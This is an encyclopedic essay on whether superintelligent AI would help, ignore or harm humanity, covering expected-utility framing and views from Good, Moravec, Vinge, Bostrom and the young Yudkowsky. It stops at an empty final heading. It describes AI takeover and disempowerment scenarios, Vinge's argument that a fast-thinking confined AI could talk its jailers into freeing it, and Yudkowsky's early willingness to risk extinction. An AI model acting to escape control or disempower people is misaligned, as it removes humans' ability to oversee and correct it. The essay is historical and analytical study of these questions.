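# Superhuman AI and human welfare: would it benefit people or be indifferent to them?

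## The question and what counts as worse than neutral

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, from mathematics and engineering to planning and persuasion. Since the 1960s, people who take the prospect seriously have disagreed about what it would do to humanity. It might cure diseases, end ageing and raise people's abilities toward its own. Or it might pursue a goal unrelated to people and use up what they need to live. Other futures fall in between, including some in which humans live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. The disagreement is partly about how likely each outcome is, and partly about whether a good enough chance of the benefits would justify the risk to human survival.

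### Goals and utility functions

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the example of filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble. By "intelligence" he meant, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. In that sense, if we know only that an AI is superintelligent, we know how well it would pursue its goals but not what they are. Bostrom imagined AIs whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi or to make as many paperclips as possible. He thought such AIs would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Whether great intelligence would bring moral concern with it is a separate, long-running debate.

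A utility function describes an agent's goals by giving every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Utility function*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, gives the example of an agent that pursues chocolate ice cream. The agent wants the ice cream, not utility itself, and the number only measures how strongly it pursues the ice cream compared with other things. Nothing in the mathematics requires a utility function to include human welfare.

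Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much better or worse each outcome is, as well as on how the outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose walking dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Carrying the umbrella is then worth 5 for certain, and leaving it at home is worth 4 on average (40% of 10). If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, at an average of 4.4 against 4. Similarly, to judge a gamble between immortality and extinction, one has to know how much better the first is, and how much worse the second, than what people would otherwise get, as well as which they prefer.

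### The neutral baseline

The neutral baseline is how humanity would fare if no one built a superintelligence. An outcome is better than neutral if people fare better than that, and worse than neutral if they fare worse.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents the possible futures as a tree. The first split is over whether AI becomes able to outperform people at every economically valuable task. If it doesn't, the future is "more of the same", in which AI poses no threat to human existence and, in the paper's calculations, the economy keeps growing at 1.75% a year.

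Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. He also expects the danger to humanity as a whole to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks it is more like a risky operation for advanced heart disease, because declining it leaves the existing danger in place. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay would give researchers more time to make superintelligence safe but would also lengthen humanity's exposure to dangers such as engineered organisms, which a superintelligence could help to contain.

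Much confusion comes from switching baselines partway through an argument. Suppose an AI ignores people and lets them age and die as they always have. It has done no harm relative to the neutral baseline, but it has withheld an enormous good relative to the lives it could have given them. It looks like a catastrophe when compared with an imaginary present in which nobody ages.

### What could happen to people

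In the upgrade outcome, which is far above neutral, a superintelligence greatly improves human lives or raises humans toward its own abilities. Bostrom's version has cures for all diseases and therapies that return the old and sick to youthful vigour. He mentions more radical possibilities, such as copying human minds into computers, but his argument does not need them.

Being left alone is neutral for people, or very close to it. In this case, the AI leaves or uses only matter and energy that people were never going to use, and human history continues with its usual diseases and dangers.

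Disempowerment is much harder to rank against neutral. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. They add that this could happen while people survive and even prosper, and that it need not begin with a disaster, since people might hand over one decision after another. Someone who cares only about health, wealth and happiness could rank a prosperous version above neutral, while someone who prizes self-government could rank it well below.

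Growiec and Prettner do not fully resolve this difficulty. They count permanent disempowerment as "doom", along with extinction. Yet in their best scenario, "cornucopia", AI also makes the key decisions and humans cannot interfere, because slow human judgement would otherwise hold back growth. Their tree separates the two scenarios by whether the AI's goals fit human flourishing and stay open to correction. Their cornucopia might well count as permanent disempowerment under the Sienickis' definition.

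Extinction is worse than neutral because everyone alive loses the years they had left and no one comes after them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from irreversible collapse, in which some people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. They also argue that the claim that AI could cause extinction needs separate support. People live in many places and can adapt, so showing that AI could cause terrible disruption does not show that it could kill everyone.

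Lasting suffering, meaning long lives that are worse than no life at all, is worse than extinction. Many calculations leave it out because of a technical convention. Growiec and Prettner, for example, set the utility of death at zero and assume that the utility of the living never falls below it. They mention physical and mental suffering under AI rule as a possible side effect of growth, but in their calculations nothing can be worse than extinction. Anyone who thinks such a future is possible should allow for a worst case with utility below zero.

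### Indifferent motives and their effects

To separate an AI's motives from its effects, suppose it ranks outcomes by G + wH, where G measures success at its other goals, H measures human welfare and w is the weight it puts on that welfare. A benevolent AI has a large positive w, and an AI with slight concern for people has a w just above zero. A malicious AI has a negative w, so it would give up some success at its other goals to make people worse off. An indifferent AI has a w of exactly zero, so if two outcomes have the same G, it has no preference between one in which people thrive and one in which they die.

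If an AI gives H zero weight, what happens to H depends on what the AI does for the sake of G. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a well-known illustration in his answers to questions from the public, which appear in Tegmark (2015), *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project need not hate ants to flood an anthill in the valley. An anthill on the next hillside would survive because the water doesn't reach it, even though the engineer's attitude to ants is the same.

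Growiec and Prettner put the same thought into an economic model. Their AI maximises output of a good that people do not consume, under a budget in which everything it produces is either used up or invested. Food and energy for humans use resources without adding to that output, so the AI supplies none, and people die even though it has no hostility toward them. The claim that an indifferent AI would want those particular resources needs defending, and the usual defence is that more of them would help with almost any goal.

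Good motives can fail in a similar way. In another of their scenarios, the AI does aim at human consumption, but its description of consumption omits something vital, such as fresh water or breathable air. The AI then cuts that item to the minimum and kills the people it meant to help. "Worse than neutral" therefore always describes results for people, whatever the AI's motives, and an AI that is indifferent to people can still leave them no worse off.

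### A simple decision rule

Suppose for now that there are only two possible results of building a superintelligence. With probability p it brings the upgrade, which is worth B more than the baseline. Otherwise it brings a bad outcome that is worth L less. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, values an act by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the baseline counts as zero, building is worth pB − (1 − p)L and not building is worth nothing. Building is therefore favoured when

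pB > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(B + L).

If the upgrade is exactly as good as the bad outcome is bad (B = L), the threshold is one half, so any better-than-even chance of the upgrade justifies building. If the bad outcome is nine times as bad as the upgrade is good (L = 9B), the threshold is 9B/10B, or 90%. Two people who held these two views would disagree about whether to build even if both put the chance of the upgrade at 80%. The first would expect a gain of 0.8B − 0.2B = 0.6B, while the second would expect a loss of B, since 0.8B − 1.8B = −B.

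Economists often state the rule in terms of tolerable risk. Markus Academy (2023), a summary of a talk by the economist Charles Jones, gives the maximum as one minus the ratio of utilities in the two scenarios. This is the same rule when the bad outcome is death and death counts as zero. Bostrom, for example, assumes in his simplest model that people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Extinction would take away 40 years, and success would add 1,360. The threshold for p is therefore 40/1,400, a little under 3%, so in this model launching at once would raise life expectancy even if the chance of universal death were as high as 97%.

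Growiec and Prettner get very different answers because they model the upgrade as faster growth in consumption, and extra consumption is worth less and less to people who already have plenty. The risk worth taking depends almost entirely on how fast that value falls. In one set of cases, the economy grows at 30% a year after a successful launch and the planner discounts the future at 3%. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction. With a somewhat steeper decline, which they consider more realistic, the tolerable risk falls to 0.28% (their prose mistakenly gives 0.0028%, but their table has the correct figure). In the terms used above, L is about 1.2 times B in the first case and about 356 times B in the second.

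*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) explains most of the difference between these results and Bostrom's. Added years of life do not lose value the way added consumption does, because they are in the same units as the lives put at risk. The size of B therefore depends heavily on whether one expects a superintelligence to make people rich or to stop them dying.

### What the rule leaves out

The first omission is the outcomes between the upgrade and the disaster. Suppose there is a 50% chance of the upgrade, which is worth B, a 30% chance of being left alone, which is worth zero, and a 20% chance of a disaster twice as bad as the upgrade is good. Building comes out slightly ahead, at 0.5B − 0.4B = 0.1B. Someone who counted being left alone as a disaster would get 0.5B − B = −0.5B and refuse to build. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals differ from those its makers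 intended) would not necessarily kill everyone, and suggests replacing the probability of extinction with the expected share of people who die.

The rule compares building now with never building, but the realistic alternative may be to build later. With B equal to L and a 60% chance of the upgrade, building now beats never building. But if ten more years of safety research would raise that chance to 90%, waiting could be better still, even though people would die in the meantime. When Bostrom allows for delay, he favours moving quickly toward the capability and then, in many of his cases, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

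B and L also depend on whose gains and losses are counted. Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist. If future generations count as well, the loss from extinction is far greater than 40 years per person, although the gain from a safe upgrade is also greater. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Bostrom observes that, among people alive today, the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch than the young and comfortable.

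Even a superintelligence that aimed at human welfare would have to take a side in disputes like these. Growiec and Prettner compare three standard ways of adding up welfare. An AI that maximised total welfare might fill the world with people whose lives are barely worth living. One that maximised the average would have a reason to keep the population small, through birth control or harsher means. One that considered only the worst-off person would redistribute until everybody had the same. Each outcome is an improvement by some people's standards but could be worse than neutral for many others.

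Some philosophers doubt that a single average can settle such a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes challenges to expected utility theory from outcomes of infinite value, goods that no common scale can compare, probabilities too vague to state as one number, and people who reasonably dislike risk more than the theory allows. All four could apply to a decision about superintelligence. Vague probabilities are probably the most pressing problem in practice, since published guesses at the chance of disaster range from almost nothing to near certainty.

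## The first writers to weigh the two outcomes, 1965 to 1998

### I. J. Good's docile machine

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, and helped build and run some of the first electronic computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

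People who quote this passage often drop the proviso, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good expected the machine itself to explain to people how to control it. This is strange, because the machine would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to control it, and Good said little about how to make it so. He thought people would teach it much as they teach a child, by "positive and negative reinforcement", but he was mainly thinking of teaching it language and meaning.

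He had been more direct about motives a few years earlier. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected properly "motivated" machines to give useful political and economic advice. This advice would be needed because the machines would also cause problems, such as overpopulation once they had eliminated disease. To anyone who doubted that a machine without feelings could have motives, he replied that a homing missile already behaves as if it had them. The danger he named in that chapter was conflict between machines, so he wanted a single machine under United Nations control. If America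 and Russia built one each, he supposed the two would meet and decide to merge.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The alternative he compared it with was therefore a future in which people might not survive. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". It could give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it could make humanity redundant.

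The uncertain sign should have changed the calculation. If a gain of a million Keyneses and a loss of a million were equally likely, the machine would be worth nothing on average and nobody should pay for it. Good went straight on to discuss how much money a project might raise, as though the sign were positive. This is a little surprising, since the same paper mentions maximising expected utility as the principle of rational choice. In his conclusions, he judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but he didn't estimate how likely it was to make people better off.

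### Moravec's artificial children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he welcomed it. He observed that people inherit both genes, which build their bodies, and culture, which supplies much of what they know and can do. Libraries and computers now hold a growing share of that culture, and machines increasingly maintain it. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can evolve without human biology. Moravec called this a genetic takeover and thought it would leave our DNA "out of a job".

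Moravec could call this "not oblivion" because he cared more about minds than about bodies. A person's genes usually live on in children and other relatives, but much of what the person has learned dies with them, and he thought this a terrible waste. He thought some people might even move their own minds into machines, and imagined a robot surgeon that works through a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, simulating every neuron in a computer. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book, Leithauser thought Moravec was asking readers to redraw the tree of life so that its main division ran between organic and inorganic life instead of between plants and animals.

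Moravec's future is hard to place between upgrade and extinction because he judged it by whether human culture continues, rather than by the welfare of living people. The takeover succeeds by his standard, but calling the machines our children doesn't settle what happens to the people. Human children tend to look after their parents because evolution and upbringing gave them attachments. A robot would have such attachments only if its makers managed to put them in.

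Moravec did not think people could stay as they were. In a 1995 interview, part of which Elon University reproduces, he argued that evolution had adapted people to villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, and that most of them would starve if they tried to give up modern technology. He proposed that people change themselves and also build "robot children" suited to the new conditions. His next book described a more comfortable future for those who did not change. According to *The Futurist* (1999), he now expected robots to support humanity in a long retirement of unprecedented wealth, health and pleasure, perhaps from 2050, though people might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve. That outcome is well above neutral for health and wealth, but it would also disempower people.

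The more radical version still has followers. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose guests all worked in AI. The host congratulated them on being the last generation that would have to think about biological reproduction, since they could upload their consciousnesses instead.

### Vinge on what might be worse than extinction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was much less confident that the machines would be benevolent. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human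 intelligence drives progress and the old models of human affairs stop working. He thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins.

Vinge thought the result could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was possible, but he did not think it was the scariest possibility. He suggested thinking about the different ways people relate to animals. A world run by superhuman minds would still have plenty of jobs for minds of roughly human ability, such as running a device or handling some low-level function inside a larger intelligence. Some of these minds might only process signals. Others might be quite human-like, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person of our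 time in a mental hospital. Perhaps none of them would be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to human beings.

In this scenario, Vinge's superhuman minds keep human-like minds because they are useful, much as people breed farm animals, so neither hatred nor simple neglect explains it. An AI that gives human welfare zero weight could therefore do worse than ignore people, if something like a person happened to be useful to it. Vinge did not argue that this was likely. A superhuman designer might well find a better component than a human-like mind, and would then have no use for such minds.

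Vinge spent more effort on whether people could prevent a bad outcome. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge rejected the barriers with a thought experiment about a prisoner locked in his house with limited access to data, whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Given some years of his own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free. Ten years of planning would take a little over five minutes of the jailers' time. The argument depends on the jailers wanting advice, but if they ignored everything the prisoner said, they would have no reason to keep him.

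Vinge objected to built-in rules on economic grounds. The best-known example of such rules is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Vinge believed that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. He also thought that military and economic competition would keep any government from stopping progress toward the singularity. His argument against rules would be strong if they greatly reduced a machine's ability, but he gave that as his opinion and did not try to measure the reduction. If it were small, builders would have much less reason to leave the rules out.

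He did admire the dream behind Asimov's laws. He pictured a "willing slave" with a thousand times a person's capabilities. It could satisfy that person's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free, but making it willing would be difficult.

Vinge also recalled a rule, which he attributed to Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He loved the idea but reported that most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it. A slightly different version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, is gloomier because it leaves out both the willing slave and Good's rule.

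### Raising human intelligence instead

The alternative was to make people superhuman. Vinge called this intelligence amplification and thought it probably easier than building an AI from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems of development in humans. He claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His suggestions for going further included human-computer teams in chess tournaments, software to make groups cleverer than their members, and eventually direct links between brains and computers.

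Vinge had hoped to show that this route was clearly safer, because people would take part in the change. By the end of the essay he was no longer sure. One of his readers said that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, so a creature designed from scratch might be kinder than one built on "fang and talon". He concluded only that these projects deserved consideration and might give people more options.

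Even the best case troubled Vinge. In it, people became their own successors and lived as long as they liked, and anyone who preferred not to change was treated kindly. But a mind that never grew would be repeating itself like a tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been. And if minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, Vinge thought, the new era would no longer fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate people who stay more or less the same. A large enough upgrade might leave nobody we would recognise as having benefited from it.

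### Bostrom's park benches and the 1998 discussion

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's ideas, together with posts from the Extropians mailing list, whose members were mostly enthusiasts for radical technology. Much of the argument was about whether people could predict anything about the world after the singularity. Vinge had compared an ordinary human's grasp of superhuman minds to a goldfish's grasp of humans. Hanson answered that goldfish can't think abstractly about anything, whereas people can reason about minds more capable than their own. Nick Bostrom explained that the question mattered because if nobody could know anything about that world, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well.

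Bostrom thought that people could know a good deal about a superintelligence's values, because they would create it and could influence what it valued. He thought it would have the values its makers intended unless they made a serious mistake. He also thought it was a mistake to expect every sufficiently intelligent being to rebel and take up a worthier goal, because that tendency was at most a feature of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build it.

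This removes only one of Vinge's worries. Vinge imagined rules restraining a machine that wanted something else, and on Bostrom's account a machine built without mistakes would have no contrary wishes to restrain. But Bostrom gives no reason for treating serious mistakes as the exception. Programmers make mistakes all the time, and an error in describing some other goal can produce a park-bench maximiser that nobody wanted. Bostrom's later and more famous example, the AI that makes paperclips, has the same structure, but by then he was far more worried about getting the goal wrong.

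He went on to propose what he called the track hypothesis. For each value that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, there is a state of the world that contains as much of the valued thing as possible. Bostrom called these states attractors and suggested that history would settle into one of them. A superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and arrange the matter it reached into whatever structures best served the chosen value. Once history was on a track toward an attractor, it would continue until it got there.

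If the track hypothesis is right, it matters a great deal which value prevails. One of Bostrom's examples was a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. Human bodies are probably not the most efficient way to turn matter into pleasure, so people could disappear even if a superintelligence carried out its makers' sincere wishes without error. In that comment, Bostrom did not say what would happen to people alive at the time. He also treated the values of "influential people" as decisive, so anyone those people overlooked might not benefit.

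David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, asked whether, if artificial beings were going to replace organic humans, "can we design those successors to think of themselves as human?" The other possibility was that people would become obsolete. Brin compared humanity to a parent who wants the children to be better, and he hoped that our descendants would look back with some respect on what he called "souped-up cavemen". Like Good in 1965, he was pessimistic about where humanity was already heading. Weapons of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups, and he thought everyone was doomed without a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom.

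Bostrom thought it most important to get the successor's goals right, while Brin focused on how it would see itself. A successor that saw itself as human would not necessarily treat people well, since humans have enslaved and killed one another throughout history, and a machine with no human identity might still serve people faithfully. One advantage of Brin's hope is that a successor that regarded itself as one of us might preserve things its designers had forgotten to write down. But he offered it as a question and had no method for bringing it about.

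Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, doubted that identity could be relied on so heavily. He observed that changing a familiar thing beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when every step is an improvement. He called this "death forward" and advised people to think of themselves as processes. People who can't think of themselves that way may find the upgrade almost as frightening as the alternative.

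Others doubted that superintelligence would take over at all. The physicist Michael Nielsen distinguished a "dominant" AI, which seizes control of everything people care about controlling, from a "limited" one. He noted that Richard Feynman, for all his intelligence, never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth. Superintelligent machines might occupy a niche that people don't use and have little reason to compete with them for resources, in which case their indifference would be harmless. This depends on the machines staying in their niche, and the ones Bostrom described would use all the matter they could reach.

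The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of other people and organisations, so it would have to fit into the existing economy and work largely at its pace. On the mailing list, Hal Finney noted that butterflies, lice and cockroaches live alongside people without understanding them, and Michael Lorrey expected there to be "niches and reservations" for anyone who fell behind. These arguments were about how predictable or disruptive superhuman minds would be, and only incidentally about whether they would be safe. More's argument holds only while the machine needs other people's help, and it might stop needing that help once it had its own robots and factories.

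### The missing probabilities

Nearly all these writers agreed that machines far cleverer than people were possible and might arrive within decades. They also often argued by analogy with how people treat other species, such as rabbits or bacteria. Such analogies can support almost any conclusion, because people farm some species, exterminate others and never notice most of them. They also leave out the most hopeful feature of the human position, which is that people will design at least the first superintelligent machines, whereas rabbits had no say in the design of human beings. Good in 1959 and Bostrom in 1998 both saw that the design might decide the outcome, but neither worked out how reliably a designer could give a machine the intended aim.

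Nor did anyone put odds on extinction or on the upgrade. Vinge came closest in September 1998, when he told the mailing list how he would bet, though he called betting foolish. He thought the most likely course was a very abrupt takeoff from a large number of small, networked computers. His second choice was that there would be no singularity, because people would never learn to manage such complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle merging of humanity and its machines. Vinge was ranking whether and how superhuman intelligence might arrive, and he insisted that the form of the world afterwards was "not at all specified". Eliezer Yudkowsky said in the discussion that he could probably build a superhuman intelligence himself.

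Mitchell Porter then jokingly posted that he had discovered what would happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would not uplift human beings, but he was still uncertain whether it would leave them entirely alone. The serious contributors had no better method for choosing between those outcomes.

Good changed his mind that year. The IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat later obtained it from Good's assistant. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, about the survival of man, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

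## Yudkowsky's case for building it anyway, and his retraction, 1996 to 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who told the 1998 discussion that he could probably build a superhuman intelligence himself, later became the best-known advocate of the view that a superintelligence would kill everyone. But from 1996, when he was seventeen, he urged people to build one as fast as they could, and he kept urging it after accepting that it might kill them all. His posts and web pages from those years show what he believed. The evidence for how he changed his mind is weaker, because much of it comes from essays he wrote in 2008. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) admitted that he couldn't stand to read his old writing, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure when things had happened and in what order.

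### "The Powers will be ethical"

In November 1996, the post *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* announced Yudkowsky's (1996) new web essay to a mailing list. The essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. Some readers thought this sounded like worship. Two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) explained why he expected the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, to be ethical.

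Yudkowsky started from the fact that people do most things for the sake of something else. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. Questioning such goals is useful, because a tissue within reach makes the walk unnecessary. But anyone who keeps asking for reasons soon reaches goals that came from evolution or upbringing and that nothing justifies. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would question those too, and would form the idea of a goal that justifies itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. He expected such a goal to hold for every mind, much as a first cause of the universe would depend on nothing else. A superintelligence that hadn't yet found the meaning would make finding it an interim goal, and this might override whatever its makers had built in.

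Yudkowsky therefore opposed rules like Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thought might backfire. He argued that if human lives had objective meaning, the Powers would know it and would not kill people. If human lives had no such meaning, he wrote, "I - ethically speaking - don't care if we get ground up for spare atoms." He believed that human lives had meaning, partly on faith and partly for reasons he had not published.

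The tissue example supports much less than Yudkowsky needed. A tissue within reach makes the walk pointless because the person still wants to stop the itch. Stopping the itch would be pointless in the same way only if the person had some further aim that it failed to serve. A superintelligence could notice that nothing justifies its final goal and keep pursuing it.

### Three questions about humanity's fate

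By September 1998 Yudkowsky no longer assumed that "ethical" meant "good for people". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he recalled once taking the Powers' ethics to mean that he would survive and become one of them. He was still sure they would be ethical, but he thought they might take people apart for atoms out of "simple efficiency", even if people were no threat to them.

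The same year, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) reduced the matter to three questions. Would superintelligences still care about efficiency, or need atoms for anything? Would they consider humans valuable? If so, would they upgrade people by force? He described what would happen to humans under each combination of answers.

| Does it need atoms or efficiency? | Does it value humans? | Would it upgrade them by force? | What happens to people |
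|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Does not arise | They die |
| Yes | Yes | Efficiency decides | They become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient; perhaps only the "valuable" part of them remains |
| No | Yes | Yes | They become superintelligences |
| No | Yes | No | They live on, probably as software in simulated worlds, until they "grow up" |
| No | No | Does not arise | They probably get all the computing capacity they want, or keep their atoms and are left alone |

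As with Hawking's anthill, whether indifference is deadly depends on what the superintelligence needs. The table also shows that people might fare badly even if a superintelligence valued them. If it valued one thing about people and cared about efficiency, it could keep that thing and discard the rest, as in the universe of pure pleasure that Bostrom imagined in his 1998 comment.

Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and they changed from month to month. He concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" which row was true, and added that he didn't need one. He had explained in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that his commitment barely changed as the probabilities of the good and bad outcomes varied between 0% and 90%.

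That position is extreme under the simple decision rule, in which the upgrade is worth B more than the baseline and the bad outcome is worth L less. Someone who would still build at a 90% chance of death must think that 0.1B is at least 0.9L, so L can be at most a ninth of B. Yudkowsky thought the loss was small because every earlier generation had died and humanity was certain to die out within a billion years, and he asked whether it was so horrible to die while giving birth to something greater. Someone who cares mainly about people's lives over the next fifty years would put L much higher.

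### The compact and other ways to survive

Yudkowsky also listed sixteen ways something like human life might continue after the singularity, many from science fiction. He gave a "moderate probability" to "leakage", in which our universe is a poor place for superintelligences and easy to leave, so they go elsewhere and humanity keeps its world.

Yudkowsky's "Mortal/Singularity Compact" was a bargain in which every superintelligence in the universe gives a quintillionth of its available capacity to the species that created it. He supposed that about one species in a quintillion can check how earlier superintelligences behaved before it builds its own. Presumably a species that found the earlier creators dead would refuse to go ahead, so a superintelligence that wanted others to appear would have a reason to be generous, in proportion to the small chance that anyone was checking. People would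 live on their share until they were intelligent enough to join the superintelligences or, if human life turned out to be meaningless, to kill themselves.

How much people would get depends on how much the superintelligence has. A quintillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 megawatts, less than one large power station produces. A quintillionth of all the starlight in our galaxy would be hundreds of thousands of times humanity's present energy use. A superintelligence could keep to the compact without caring about people, but it would have to care whether other species built superintelligences. Yudkowsky gave the idea a low probability.

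Yudkowsky gave the same rating to an "archive" of human personalities, in which a person's earlier selves keep running while later versions grow into something unrecognisable. This would ease Vinge's worry about minds that outgrow the people they once were. Yudkowsky thought the archive was probably the most fun option for a human being.

Near the end of the list he put "weird motivations", which he rated "very slightly plausible". These were essentially arbitrary goals, perhaps including ones that humans had programmed in. Bostrom's park-bench maximiser and nearly everything Yudkowsky later feared would belong here. At the time he called such goals "totally improbable" and warned that trying to install them was incredibly dangerous.

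His reason was that arbitrary goals would not survive repeated redesign. If an AI loses a well-justified goal while rewriting itself, it can work the goal out again from the reasons for it, but an arbitrary goal that disappears once will never return. He thought people somewhat more intelligent than average already tend to replace evolution's goals with their own. He gave an 85% chance that at some level of intelligence well-justified goals become certain to prevail over arbitrary ones, at least in AIs that humans could design. But an AI that chooses its own changes would judge them by the goals it already has, so one that wants park benches has a reason to make sure it keeps wanting them.

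The 85% applies only to how an AI's goals would develop. It is not the probability that humans would survive, because Yudkowsky now accepted that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms".

### How the meaningless case was supposed to cancel out

One entry on the list was that life is meaningless. A superintelligence might become certain that every goal has zero value, and then stop. Yudkowsky thought this moderately probable but said he didn't worry about it, because it "cancels out" of any calculation about what to do.

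Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, spelled out the calculation for Bostrom. An AI that starts with no goals considers whether at least one goal has nonzero value or all goals have zero value. If all have zero value, every choice is equally good, so that possibility gives the AI no reason to prefer one act to another.

In symbols, let q be the unknown probability that something has value, and let U(a) be the value of an act a if something does. The expected value of the act is

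qU(a) + (1 − q) × 0 = qU(a).

The difference between two acts a and b is then q(U(a) − U(b)). A smaller q shrinks the difference but never changes which act is better, as long as q is above zero. The AI can therefore act as if something has value even if the chance is one in a thousand. Yudkowsky thought that goals would follow from this without help from programmers. For example, an AI with the general rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it would have a reason to think about the unknown valuable goal.

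Yudkowsky had used the same step to argue that people ought to build a superintelligence, and in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) he reconstructed the argument as he had made it in about 1997. If life has no meaning, it makes no difference what anyone does, so we can act as though it has one. Humans are still arguing about what the meaning is and probably can't work it out, so they need a superintelligence to do it. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that wiping out humanity is right, or that nothing is right or wrong. In the second case, building it can't be wrong either. Yudkowsky warned that he did not trust his memory of the details, but his posts from 1996 to 1999 contain most of these steps, so the reconstruction is probably close.

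### Why it does not cancel out

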